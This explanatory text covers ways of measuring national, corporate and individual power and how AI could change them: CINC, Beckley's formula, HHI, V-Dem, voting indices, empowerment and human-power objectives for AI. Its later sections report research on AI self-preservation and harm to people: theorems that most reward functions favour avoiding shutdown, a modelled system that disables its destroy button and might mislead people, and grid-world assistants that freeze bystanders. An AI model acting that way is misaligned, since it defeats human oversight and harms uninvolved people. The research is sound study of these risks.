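Counting resources is tempting because it is faster than waiting for outcomes. *Methods of National Power Analysis* (Kitchen, 2026) points out that the only way to verify that an actor has power is to see it succeed, but policymakers want to know who is powerful now. Outcomes can also be misleading. The United States failed to get what it wanted in Vietnam, yet few people would say it was less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s.

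### Two formulas for the power of countries

The standard measure of a country's resources is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which averages the country's shares of the world total on six items: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. Scores can therefore range from 0 to 1, as *Commitment Problems*, a chapter on modelling conflict, explains. A country with a tenth of the world total on every item would score 0.1.

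The political scientist Michael Beckley objected in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that such indices count a country's resources but leave out the cost of maintaining them. A billion poor farmers produce a great deal, but they eat most of it, so little is left to pay for a fleet. Beckley instead multiplies GDP by GDP per person, which gives a higher score to countries that are both large and efficient.

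The two formulas can rank the same countries in opposite orders. Take an invented pair, one populous and one rich, with these shares of the world total:

| Item | Populous country | Rich country |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 20% | 1% |
| Urban population | 14% | 2% |
| Iron and steel production | 10% | 3% |
| Energy consumption | 8% | 4% |
| Military spending | 4% | 6% |
| Military personnel | 16% | 2% |
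| **Average (CINC)** | **12%** | **3%** |

By CINC, the populous country is four times as powerful. It has 1.6 billion people and a GDP of $3,000 per person, or $4.8 trillion in total. The rich country has 80 million people and $50,000 per person, or $4 trillion. Beckley's formula gives

populous: 4.8 trillion × 3,000 = 14,400 trillion

rich: 4 trillion × 50,000 = 200,000 trillion

so the rich country is about 14 times as powerful.

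A third measure, *surplus domestic product*, puts the two countries much closer together. Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed it in 2020, and the textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* describes it as GDP minus the least a country must spend to keep its population alive. If survival costs $1,000 per person a year, the populous country has $3.2 trillion left and the rich one $3.92 trillion, a lead of only about 1.2 to 1. Both this measure and Beckley's reduce a country's score to account for the cost of feeding its people, but by very different amounts.

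The measures disagree in the same way about a real pair of countries, the United States and China. China overtook the United States in the CINC data in the mid-1990s, but Beckley's formula still puts the United States ahead. Using the 2025 shares of world GDP given earlier and populations of 340 million and 1.4 billion, the United States is nearly ten times as powerful as China at market exchange rates, but only about twice as powerful at purchasing-power parity.

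The choice of exchange rate matters this much because GDP enters Beckley's formula twice. GDP times GDP per person equals GDP squared divided by population, so any error in GDP is squared. Kitchen gives the example of Nigeria, whose statisticians updated their methods in 2014 and raised the country's measured GDP by 89%. Nigeria's power score under Beckley's formula would have risen to about 3.6 times its previous level (1.89²), although only the estimate of GDP had changed.

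### How well the scores predict who wins

CINC is by far the most widely used of these measures, so its record at prediction matters. Researchers usually compare two states using a *capability ratio*, which is one state's score divided by the sum of both. For the populous country above, this is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.03) = 0.8.

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well the capability ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes, in which states threaten or use force against each other. They found it "barely better than random guessing". They then used machine learning on the same data to build a new measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, which predicted outcomes better by an order of magnitude.

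Since both measures use the same data, much of CINC's weakness must come from how it combines them. An average gives every item the same weight in every dispute, but steel production, for instance, might matter a great deal in a long war between neighbours and very little in a naval stand-off. Machine learning can pick up such patterns if they exist.

The choice of measure also affected other findings. When Carroll and Kenkel put their score into 18 earlier analyses that had used the standard measure as a control, the models usually fitted better, including on data not used to fit them. In another replication, they found that conflict is always most likely when the state that benefits least from the existing arrangement has most of the power, contrary to the original study's conclusion.

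These results don't show that the new score is a good measure of power in general. A measure can be ten times better than the capability ratio and still improve only modestly on guessing. If the ratio removed 1% of the error left by guessing, for example, a measure ten times better would remove 10%. The recorded disputes are also a selected sample, because a state that expects to lose may give way before any dispute begins. Those that remain tend to be disputes in which both sides thought they had a chance, which are the hardest to predict. The capability ratio might do better at predicting which states give way quietly, but few datasets include demands that never led to a confrontation.

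Kitchen thinks many users have misunderstood CINC. Scholars designed indexes like it to study how major powers balance against one another over long periods, but analysts then used them to measure what one state can make another do. He calls this a category mistake, because power depends on the relationship between the states and on the issue. He also sees no common standard for adding naval power to financial power, so the weights in any total are arbitrary.

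### What AI could do to these proxies

Three of CINC's six items count people. In the invented comparison, those three account for 50 of the 72 percentage points that go into the populous country's score. If AI systems and robots could do the work of soldiers and factory workers, those 50 points would be much weaker evidence of the country's power.

The index could even fall as a country became stronger. If the rich country replaced half its soldiers with autonomous weapons that fought better, its share of military personnel would fall from 2% to 1% and its CINC score from 3% to about 2.8%. Steel output has a similar problem as a measure, since a country could gain a great deal of military power from software without producing more steel.

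Beckley's formula would hold up better in one respect, because people would still need food and housing even if they no longer worked. But GDP counts what is produced inside a country's borders, regardless of who owns it. If a state has a million people and a GDP of $50 billion, and a foreign company builds data centres there that add another $50 billion, GDP per person doubles and the state's score on Beckley's formula quadruples. Yet if the company can switch the machines off from abroad, the state may have become more dependent rather than more powerful.

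Carroll and Kenkel's score has a different weakness, which is that it is trained on past disputes, all of them fought or threatened by people. If AI changed which resources win disputes, the score's predictions would still reflect the old pattern until there were enough new disputes to retrain it.

Matthew Daniels and Ben Chang made an early version of this argument in *National Power After AI* (2021), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. They expected AI to change both how states create power and why they use it against one another. If they are right, an old index will need new weights for its existing items as well as an added "AI" item.

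*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes a new measure of national power specifically for AI, modelled on air power. Air power analysts sort fighter aircraft into generations, and a small fleet of the newest can beat a larger fleet of old ones. The proposed measure has four parts: the compute a country can use, and the number of frontier models it has in the newest generation, in the last three generations and in all generations together.

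They measure compute in zettaFLOPS, or 10²¹ calculations per second. By their figures, one zettaFLOPS takes about 250,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They measure *AI sovereignty*, the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI, as the share of this compute, and of the models in each generation, that comes from the nation's own sources. A country that controls 4 of the 10 zettaFLOPS it uses scores 0.4 for compute. A country that uses only 1 zettaFLOPS scores higher, at 1, if it controls all of it.

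Separating the amount of AI from control over it improves on GDP, because it would reveal the position of the state with the foreign data centres. But Clancy and Naugle assume that total compute determines a nation's power in AI, so their measure still counts a resource as power. Their own model gives reasons to doubt this assumption. Chips are of little use without electricity, cooling water and skilled staff, and an adversary can attack the buildings that house them. They report that Iran deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026. A country that kept its compute at three sites would be more exposed to attack than one that spread the same amount across 300.

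AI models are harder to count than aircraft. There is no agreed boundary between one generation of models and the next. It is also unclear whether an open-weight model downloaded from abroad should count as a country's own, since the country did not build it but nobody can take it back. Clancy and Naugle call their measures notional and have not yet calculated them for any country, but they plan to develop a simulation that would do so.

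### Companies and market concentration

Economists commonly measure how far a few firms dominate a market with the *Herfindahl–Hirschman Index* (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in percent. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10,

HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight. If the two smallest firms merged, the index would rise by 400, from 3,000 to 3,400. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. A merger in such a market is presumed to harm competition if it raises the index by more than 100.

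The HHI avoids some of the trouble with national indices because it adds up only sales in a single market. Kitchen likewise finds that aggregation works best on economic, financial and technological questions, where money provides a common unit. But very different markets can have nearly the same HHI. For example, a market has a score of 3,020 if one firm has 50% of sales, two others have 20% and 10%, and twenty more have 1% each.

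The HHI doesn't measure how much buyers depend on their suppliers, which is a larger problem for research on AI. Two hospitals might each buy an AI system in a market with an HHI of 3,000. One can change supplier in a day, while the other has built its records, staff training and safety checks around a single product and would need a year. The supplier has far more leverage over the second hospital, even though the HHI is the same for both.

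The HHI also does not measure dependence further up the supply chain. If all four firms in the example rent their chips from the same company, that company could cut them all off, but the HHI for their market would still be 3,000. Market share can also understate the influence of free products. An open-weight model may have no sales, and therefore no market share, even though its existence stops the sellers of closed models from raising their prices.

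To measure dependence, researchers would need data on individual customers: how much of a customer's need one supplier meets, how long a replacement would take, what the customer would lose in the meantime, and how much the supplier would lose if the customer left. A ministry might get all its AI from a company that gets only 0.1% of its revenue from the ministry. Such data would be expensive to collect, and companies would consider much of it confidential, but it would measure leverage better than market share does.

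### Turning expert judgements into scores

Some things that matter for power, such as whether courts can stop a president, have no price or quantity. V-Dem measures such things by asking experts to choose from ordered categories, such as 0 to 4 for how far a government censors the press. It usually seeks at least five experts for each question about a country.

A plain average of their answers would be misleading, because some experts are stricter than others. V-Dem therefore uses a statistical model that estimates the country's underlying level together with each expert's strictness and reliability. In simplified form, the probability that an expert chooses a given category or higher is

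P = Φ(βz − τ)

Here z is the country's underlying level, β is the expert's reliability, and τ is the expert's threshold for that category. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose two experts, both with a β of 1, are deciding whether a country with a z of 0.5 deserves at least a 3. A lenient expert with a threshold of 0 gives it a 3 or higher with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%. A strict one with a threshold of 1 does so with probability Φ(−0.5), or 31%. The two would usually give the same country different scores.

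A low rating may reflect a strict expert or a bad year for the country. To help separate the two, V-Dem asks some experts to rate several countries, and also asks experts to rate short descriptions of invented ones. An expert who rates the invented countries lower than other experts do is probably strict, and V-Dem's model adjusts for that.

The result is a best estimate with a range of plausible values. A country might score 0.62, with a range from 0.55 to 0.69. An estimate of 0.58 the next year, with a range from 0.51 to 0.65, would be only weak evidence of a decline. CINC and the HHI have no such range, so a reader can't tell a real change from noise in the data.

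The range reflects disagreement among experts, so it does not cover errors they share. If every expert on a country relied on the same mistaken news reports, their answers would agree and the range would be narrow. Researchers could partly check for this by comparing the scores with facts that need little judgement, such as whether a president who lost an election left office.

V-Dem's scores cannot show whether AI caused a change, but researchers could use its method to study AI. They could ask experts how easily a ministry could replace its main AI supplier, and have the same experts rate descriptions of invented ministries to find out who rates more strictly.

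### The AI Power Disparity Index

The AI Power Disparity Index starts with four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. For each pair, it would describe the power of one actor, A, over the other, B, on six dimensions that come mainly from Dahl's 1957 framework:

| Dimension | What it covers | Example: a cloud company (A) and a university laboratory (B) |
|---|---|---|
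| Bases | Resources A can use | Chips and money |
| Means | How A uses them | Free compute for research A likes |
| Scope | What A can affect in B's behaviour | The laboratory's choice of topics |
| Degree | How far A changes the probability of a response | Dropping a critical project becomes 20 points more likely |
| Cost to A | What it costs A to influence B | $50,000 of compute |
| Cost to B | What complying costs B | A publication and some independence |

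This design addresses two of the errors Baldwin identified. It treats money and chips as bases of power, which have no effect until an actor uses them, and it describes each relationship separately. The separate columns would show, for example, when a company with enormous resources has little effect on a particular regulator.

The index would need a very large amount of data. Four groups have 12 relationships, because A's power over B is separate from B's power over A, and measuring each on six dimensions makes 72 entries. The groups are also too broad to stay useful for long, since the technology sector includes both Nvidia and a start-up with three employees. The designers suggest that the final index could split this sector into ten. The resulting 13 actors would have 156 relationships and 936 entries, many of which would need several indicators.

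The proposal also needs a clearer definition of one dimension, the cost to B. Its text defines this as the cost of complying, but the caption of its main diagram gives the cost of refusing. In its dispute with the Department of War, Anthropic would have had to give up its two restrictions if it complied, and it lost its place in the department's systems because it refused. A high cost of refusing usually gives A more power, whereas a high cost of complying gives B more reason to resist. An index that mixed up the two could get the direction of a change in power wrong.

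The designers recommend choosing the indicators with the *Delphi method*, which collects expert judgement in repeated rounds. Facilitators would recruit people from all four groups, starting with their own contacts and then adding whoever was missing, such as staff from small companies. In the first round, they would ask in general terms what the index should capture. Participants would then separately and anonymously answer questions about which actors to include, what data to use, how to handle gaps and who should publish the results. The facilitators would summarise the answers, including how much support each idea had, and participants could revise their views. The rounds would end when the answers stopped changing.

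Anonymity is especially useful here because the participants would hold very different amounts of power over one another. In a meeting, a campaigner may hesitate to contradict a famous professor, or an academic to contradict the company that funds her laboratory. However, stable answers may still be wrong. Participants from AI companies would also have a reason to favour indicators that make their employers look less powerful, and anonymity would make that harder to notice.

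The Delphi rounds would come near the start of the work. The designers follow a handbook from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which sets out ten steps for building an index:

1. Develop a theoretical framework.
2. Select data.
3. Fill in missing data.
4. Analyse how the indicators relate to one another.
5. Put them on a common scale.
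6. Weight and combine them.
7. Test how uncertain the results are and how much they depend on earlier choices.
8. Return to the data to see what drives the scores.
9. Compare the index with other indicators.
10. Present the results.

The proposal, published in September 2025, concentrates on step 1 and does not implement the index. Its examples of who has power over whom are illustrative, as is its diagram of the finished product, in which thicker arrows represent stronger power.

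Step 6 will probably be the hardest, because the choice of weights can change which actor ranks higher, and no fact about the world makes one set of weights correct. Suppose a company scores 9 out of 10 for bases and 3 for means, while a government scores 4 and 7. With equal weights, the company leads by 6 to 5.5. With 40% of the weight on bases and 60% on means, the government leads by 5.8 to 5.4.

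Adding the dimensions up would also count the same power more than once. Bases and means are causes of degree, so a company that used its money to change a law would score for having the money, for spending it and for the result. A company with vast resources but no means of using them against anyone would still score for the resources, which would overstate its power.

The designers accept that the dimensions may not be comparable, but they want a summary that policymakers can read quickly, along with the detailed profiles. Publishing the dimensions separately would be safer, with results combined only within a single issue, such as control over what university laboratories study.

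### Tests for a new measure

A measure is *valid* if it tracks what researchers say it tracks. The most direct way to check a measure of power is to use it to predict outcomes that weren't used to build it, and to compare those predictions with a simple rule's, such as always guessing the most common result. Researchers used the capability ratio for decades even though its predictions were barely better than such a rule's. For AI, researchers could score several suppliers' leverage over their customers in January, then see whether the suppliers with higher scores got better terms at the next renewal.

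Where real outcomes are rare, researchers can use exercises. Kitchen recommends simulations such as war games because they show what people would do with an advantage, what they would give up to do it, and how their opponents would respond. A hospital could run a similar exercise by disconnecting its AI supplier for a day and recording what stopped working. Players in a game risk less than real decision makers, so the results would be suggestive at best.

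AI is harder to compare over time than steel. A tonne of steel today is much the same as a tonne in 1950, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute, so a zettaFLOPS in 2030 may provide far more capability than one in 2026. A count of frontier models has the same problem if the definition of "frontier" changes every year. The time a customer needs to replace a supplier stays comparable for longer. When researchers have to change a definition, they should calculate the old and new versions side by side for several years, so that nobody mistakes a revision like Nigeria's for a shift in power.

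Researchers should also know roughly how large the error is. V-Dem's ranges cover disagreement among experts, and an index of several indicators needs a similar range to cover uncertainty about its weights. Researchers could estimate this range by recalculating the ranking with a thousand different sets of plausible weights. A company that comes first in 950 of them has a fairly secure position, but the index cannot reliably rank one that comes anywhere from first to ninth.

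Finally, people will try to game any measure that affects money or reputation. During the Vietnam War, the US defence department under Robert McNamara used enemy body counts as a key measure of progress. Kitchen says this practice distorted both military behaviour and strategy. He warns that policymakers who rely on a dashboard may come to treat a better score as the goal of policy.

Different actors would push AI power scores in different directions. A government that wanted to look strong could count announced data centres as running, or relabel one model as three. A company worried about competition law would prefer to look weak, and could define its market so broadly that its share seemed small. Independent audits would help with both problems, as would indicators that are hard to fake, such as the electricity a data centre uses.

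## Mathematical measures of power

Mathematical measures of power start from a set of rules about who can take which actions and what happens as a result, whereas CINC and V-Dem scores start from data about real countries. Anyone who accepts the rules can calculate each actor's power, even in a situation that has never arisen. But if the rules leave out something important, the result will be wrong even though it is precise.

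### Voting power

Suppose an AI company has three shareholders. The founder holds 50 votes, an investor holds 49 and an employee holds 1, and a motion needs 51 votes to pass. Lionel Penrose invented what researchers now call the *Banzhaf index* in 1946. It counts how often each voter is *critical*, meaning that a winning group would lose without that voter. Three groups can win:

| Winning group | Votes | Critical members |
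|---|---|---|
| Founder and investor | 99 | Both |
| Founder and employee | 51 | Both |
| All three | 100 | Founder only |

The founder is critical three times and the other two once each, so their shares of power are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

The *Shapley–Shubik index*, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, measures how often each voter is decisive when voters join in support of a motion one at a time, counting every possible order equally. The decisive voter is the one whose vote raises the total to at least 51. Three voters can join in six orders. In the two orders that start with the founder, the second voter is decisive, so the investor and the employee are each decisive once. The founder is decisive in the other four, because the investor and the employee have only 50 votes between them. The index is therefore 4/6, or 2/3, for the founder and 1/6 each for the investor and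 the employee.

Both indices give the investor, with 49 votes, the same power as the employee, with one. Each can pass a motion only with the founder, and the founder needs only one of them. Measuring power by number of votes would rate the investor 49 times as powerful as the employee.

The Banzhaf index is closely related to Dahl's difference in probabilities. Suppose the other two shareholders each decide by tossing a coin. A motion then passes with probability 1/2 if the investor votes yes and 1/4 if the investor votes no, so the investor's power is the difference, 1/4. The same calculation gives 3/4 for the founder and 1/4 for the employee. These three values are in the same proportions as the Banzhaf shares.

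Real shareholders don't vote at random. If the employee always votes with the founder, the two have 51 votes between them and the investor can never change a result, but both indices still assign the investor some power. The indices also ignore what each motion is about, so a vote on the canteen counts as much as a vote on selling AI to an army.

Logicians avoid the coin tosses by asking what a group can force, whatever everyone else does. The founder alone can force a motion to fail, and so can the investor and the employee together, but the investor alone can force nothing. *Representation Theorems for Actual Powers over Two-Agent General Concurrent Game Frames* (2026) distinguishes two ways of recording this. A group's *alpha powers* are all the sets of outcomes that it can keep the result within. Its *actual powers* are exactly the sets of outcomes that its possible actions leave open.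 A shareholder with 51 votes would have two actual powers, "pass" and "fail", which show that nobody else has a say. The alpha powers would also include "pass or fail", so they don't show this.

### Control over an environment

Most disputes about AI don't end in a vote. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment*, which applies to any agent that acts on its surroundings. It is the most information that the agent's actions can carry into its later states:

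E = max I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's action, S is the later state, and I(A; S) is how much someone would learn about the action from seeing the state. It is measured in *bits*, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose among its actions. If each action leads to one state with certainty, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that an agent has zero empowerment if its actions change nothing.

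*Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure of that name, explains that empowerment covers only potential influence. A hospital with an exclusive contract with one AI supplier has 0 bits of empowerment. If it can choose between two suppliers, it has 1 bit, even if it never switches. With four suppliers, it would have 2 bits.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, took a different approach and defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent a goal by a reward function R, which gives every state a value. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

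POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, with later rewards weighted less by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward in state s itself, because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step, and the formula also averages over many possible reward functions.

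In the hospital's case, suppose that each supplier's lasting value to it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Under the exclusive contract, the hospital gets 1/2 on average. With two suppliers, it can keep the better one. The probability that both are worth less than x is x², so the better one is worth

1 − ∫x² dx = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3

on average, with the integral running from 0 to 1. Four suppliers would give 4/5. By both measures the hospital loses power when it signs the exclusive contract, but each doubling of its options adds a full bit of empowerment and a shrinking amount of POWER.

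Turner and colleagues used POWER to prove that, in many environments, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. Suppose an agent can enter either a closed room or a hall that leads to two other rooms, and one of the three rooms contains something valuable. Entering the hall is better in two of the three cases. The general proof similarly shows that swapping the values of some states turns any reward function that favours the side with fewer options into one that favours the other side. An agent that has been shut down has no options left, so the theorem implies that most reward functions give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

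"Most" here means most of the ways to rearrange the values, which may not be the most likely ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to choose good reward functions. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) calls this reliance on a distribution over rewards "the known weak point" of the power-seeking theorems. It also requires any measure of power to track steering and not luck, which POWER does not fully do. The hospital with one supplier has no choice, but it scores 1/2 because its supplier might happen to be good.

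Empowerment is zero in that hospital, as it should be, but it counts outcomes whether or not anyone wants them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows this with a person who has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One AI assistant gives the person a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals, and blocks the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8³ = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. A second assistant freezes the board and lets the person reach any goal. This allows only 13 possible results (four goals, each at one of three steps, or no goal at all), or about 3.7 bits. An AI system that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore provide the switches and block the goals.

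Empowerment can also miss influence that matters. In its original form, it covers only effects the agent can sense. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but has no sensor for the box's location, so its control over the box does not count.

### People's power as a goal for AI

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, wanted a measure that an AI system could use to protect people's power without guessing what each person wants. The system would consider every goal a person might have and estimate C, the probability that the person would attain that goal if they pursued it. The person's power in bits is then

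I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum is over all the goals and ζ is greater than 1, usually 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, can attain each outcome with probability 1/2. That makes 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and therefore 0 bits. Without the square, the two people would have equal power.

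C depends on what people would do, including their mistakes. Suppose each extra option on a menu makes it harder to find the right one. At a plausible error rate, someone with 6 options picks the right one about 60% of the time and has 1.1 bits of power, while someone with 100 options picks it 7% of the time and has about −1 bit. An AI system that maximised I would therefore offer about six options, but one that maximised empowerment would offer as many as it could.

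In a successor paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive this formula from a list of conditions. For example, adding a goal that nobody can reach must not change a person's power, and a person's power across two unrelated situations must equal the sum of their power in each. A critic of the formula therefore has to reject at least one condition.

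Neutrality, the condition that only the probabilities matter and not which goals they belong to, is the most open to challenge. Suppose a citizen loses a reliable yes-or-no say over whether the country goes to war. The citizen's measured power falls by 1 bit. If a streaming service then doubles the number of films the citizen can choose from, it rises by 1 bit again. Under neutrality, the AI system doesn't have to judge which goals matter, but political power consists largely of influence over the few decisions that matter most.

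### Adding up the power of many people

An AI system that affects many people needs a rule for combining their power. Adding up the bits would allow a lot of inequality. For example, two people with 3 bits each have a total of 6, but if one has 6 and the other has 1, the total is 7. A system that maximized the total would therefore choose the unequal arrangement.

The rule in *A Fair Objective* is

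P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum is over people. Each term shrinks quickly as a person gains power, so gains by powerful people hardly affect the result. With ξ = 1, the equal pair scores 2 and the unequal pair only about 0.96. A larger ξ protects the weakest people more.

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 to protect a person's last choice. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person's term alone is 1, so no gain by the other can make up for the loss.

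This protection fails once there are more people. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, so the sum is 1.5. If one drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3 bits, the sum falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, which counts as an improvement. According to Heitzig and Potham, gains by k other people can never make up for the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect one person's last choice against gains by a million others, ξ would have to be about 20, and a system with that setting would give almost no weight to anyone but the least powerful.

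Even a rule that penalises inequality can recommend concentrating resources. Suppose two people share 10 units of compute, and a useful AI model needs 6. If each person gets 5 units, both have 0 bits and P is −1. If one person gets all 10 units and gains 10 bits as a result, P rises to almost 0. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to split resources equally unless power rises very steeply with resources. People who predict concentration and people who predict wide access disagree about, among other things, whether power rises that steeply with compute.

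One of their conditions also requires that adding an all-powerful person to a society leave P unchanged. They chose it because they worry mainly about people losing power. So P shows how weak the weakest people are, but is a poor measure of how concentrated power is. A dictator would affect P only by reducing what other people can achieve.

An AI system that pursued this objective might also protect itself. In a simple model with a pause button and a destroy button, Heitzig and Potham found that the system would usually let people pause it but disable the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. They also expect it might mislead people about one another's intentions where accurate beliefs would make cooperation harder, and that it might gain more power for itself than it gives to people. They call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole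 approach.

### What the experiments found

Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 measure in a small grid world with one robot and one simulated person. A locked door stood between the person and a green square, and the robot was not told that the person wanted to reach the square. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour in a very simple case. The experiment could not test the rule for combining people's power because it included only one person, and the 2026 paper, which is purely theoretical, does not test it either.

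Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a second person. They generated 400 random 5 × 5 grids, each with a user, a bystander and an AI assistant that could move boxes. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. (They used a version of empowerment based on how people actually behave, without the maximum.)

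| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant maximised the user's empowerment | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% of grids | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants had a reason to harm the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistants in the 96% group treated the bystander's movements as noise that made the user's goal harder to infer, so they learned to freeze the bystander. More capable assistants didn't always do more damage, which suggests that an assistant's objective matters as much as its abilities.

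They also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Across 106 grids where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new one increased it in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. A plain sum does not penalise inequality, so the obvious next experiment is to run the same grids with Heitzig and Potham's rule.

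The choice of measure affects the results even in grid worlds, which are far simpler than an economy. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with a score that rises with individual power, in 50,000 random situations. The rank correlation between the two was 0.58, so they ordered roughly four in five pairs of situations the same way. The simulation's design made agreement more likely, because every possible outcome was somebody's goal and so nothing in it resembled the useless switches.

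### Power over, power to, or neither

These measures capture different kinds of power:

| Measure | What it counts | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik | How often a voter decides the result | *Power to*, and *power over* anyone the result binds |
| Empowerment | Outcomes an agent can bring about, wanted or not | Strictly, neither |
| POWER | Average value an agent can obtain | *Power to*, mixed with luck |
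| Individual power (Heitzig and Potham) | Goals a person can reliably attain | *Power to* |

*Power over* gets the least attention, although most fears about AI companies and governments concern it. Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate people's ability to influence other people's power. Yang and colleagues come closer by measuring how an assistant affects a bystander's abilities. But a bystander can lose options they would never have used, and so behave no differently.

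*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* takes a more direct approach by considering an AI adviser that can act only by sending messages to a person. It requires that the adviser's power must be zero if the messages change nothing, and must equal the power of an agent that acts directly if the person always complies. This is a measure of *power over*, and it would suit the case of a minister who relies on an AI system for advice. Extending such measures to a whole society will be hard. Even the standard empowerment formula does not carry over directly to several agents that affect one another, according to *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026).

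### Actors who can change the rules

All these calculations assume fixed rules, but powerful actors can often change the rules. Suppose the AI company raises its threshold from 51 votes to 52. The founder and the employee can no longer pass a motion together, so the founder now needs the investor. Both indices change to 1/2 for the founder, 1/2 for the investor and 0 for the employee. Neither index includes the power to change the threshold or the power to decide which motions reach a vote, which is the agenda control that Bachrach and Baratz described.

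The formal reply is to include the rules in the model. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper does this for promises. Their robot can commit to certain behaviour, which limits what it may do later, and the model treats each history of commitments as a different state of the world. Making a rule is then an action whose effect on people's power the model can calculate. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) applies a similar idea to physical surroundings. The link between actions and outcomes stays fixed within each calculation of empowerment, but the agent can alter its environment and so increase its empowerment later.

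For the three shareholders, the enlarged game would include a vote on the threshold. If changing it takes 51 votes, the founder and the investor can remove all of the employee's power whenever they agree to. The founder would also lose some power, so might refuse unless the investor offered something in return. This account describes the employee's position much better than a 1/5 share of the power does.

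The reply works only for rule changes that the modeller thought to include. A model of Anthropic's contract talks written in January 2026 might well have covered price, terms of use and cancellation, but not the use of a 2018 procurement law to exclude the company from the department's systems. The enlarged game also has its own rules about how to change rules, and a general who stages a coup ignores those as well. Including every possible rule change is also impractical, since just ten rules with two possible forms each make 1,024 versions of the game.

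Researchers could instead calculate each actor's power under several plausible sets of rules and report how much it varies. In the shareholder example, raising the threshold by one vote lowers the founder's Banzhaf share from 60% to 50% and the employee's from 20% to zero.

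## Whether people lose political power when their labour loses value

"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit and colleagues) and "The Intelligence Curse" (Drago and Laine) both assume that AI will reduce the share of national income that goes to workers, and that citizens will lose political influence as a result. Either assumption could be wrong. AI might make workers more valuable, or workers might lose most of that share and still be able to vote out a government.

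### How the labour share could fall

Whether extra machines lower the labour share depends on how easily firms can use them in place of workers. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If labour becomes 10% more expensive relative to machines and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, σ is 0.5. If they use 20% more, σ is 2.

A standard model, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, has the form

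Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is the weight on capital. If owners and workers each earn what their last unit adds to output, then

capital's share / labour's share = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^ρ

Suppose a is 0.4 and K/L starts at 1, so capital's share is 40%. Capital per worker then rises a hundredfold. If σ is 2 (so ρ is 0.5), the ratio of capital's share to labour's rises tenfold, from 0.67 to 6.7, and capital's share rises to 87%. If σ is 0.5 (so ρ is −1), the ratio falls to a hundredth of its starting value and capital's share falls to 0.7%. If σ is exactly 1, the shares don't change. *AI and jobs* calls this the Cobb–Douglas case.

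The same formula gives wages, and the output that would be lost if everyone stopped working:

| After capital per worker rises a hundredfold | σ = 2 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | 40% → 87% | 40% → 0.7% |
| Wages | 4.6 times as high | 2.7 times as high |
| Output lost in a general strike | 84% → 24% | 100% → 100% |

Wages rise more in the case where workers lose most of their share of income. Workers in that case are much richer than before but have much less bargaining power, so rising wages are poor evidence that people are keeping that power.

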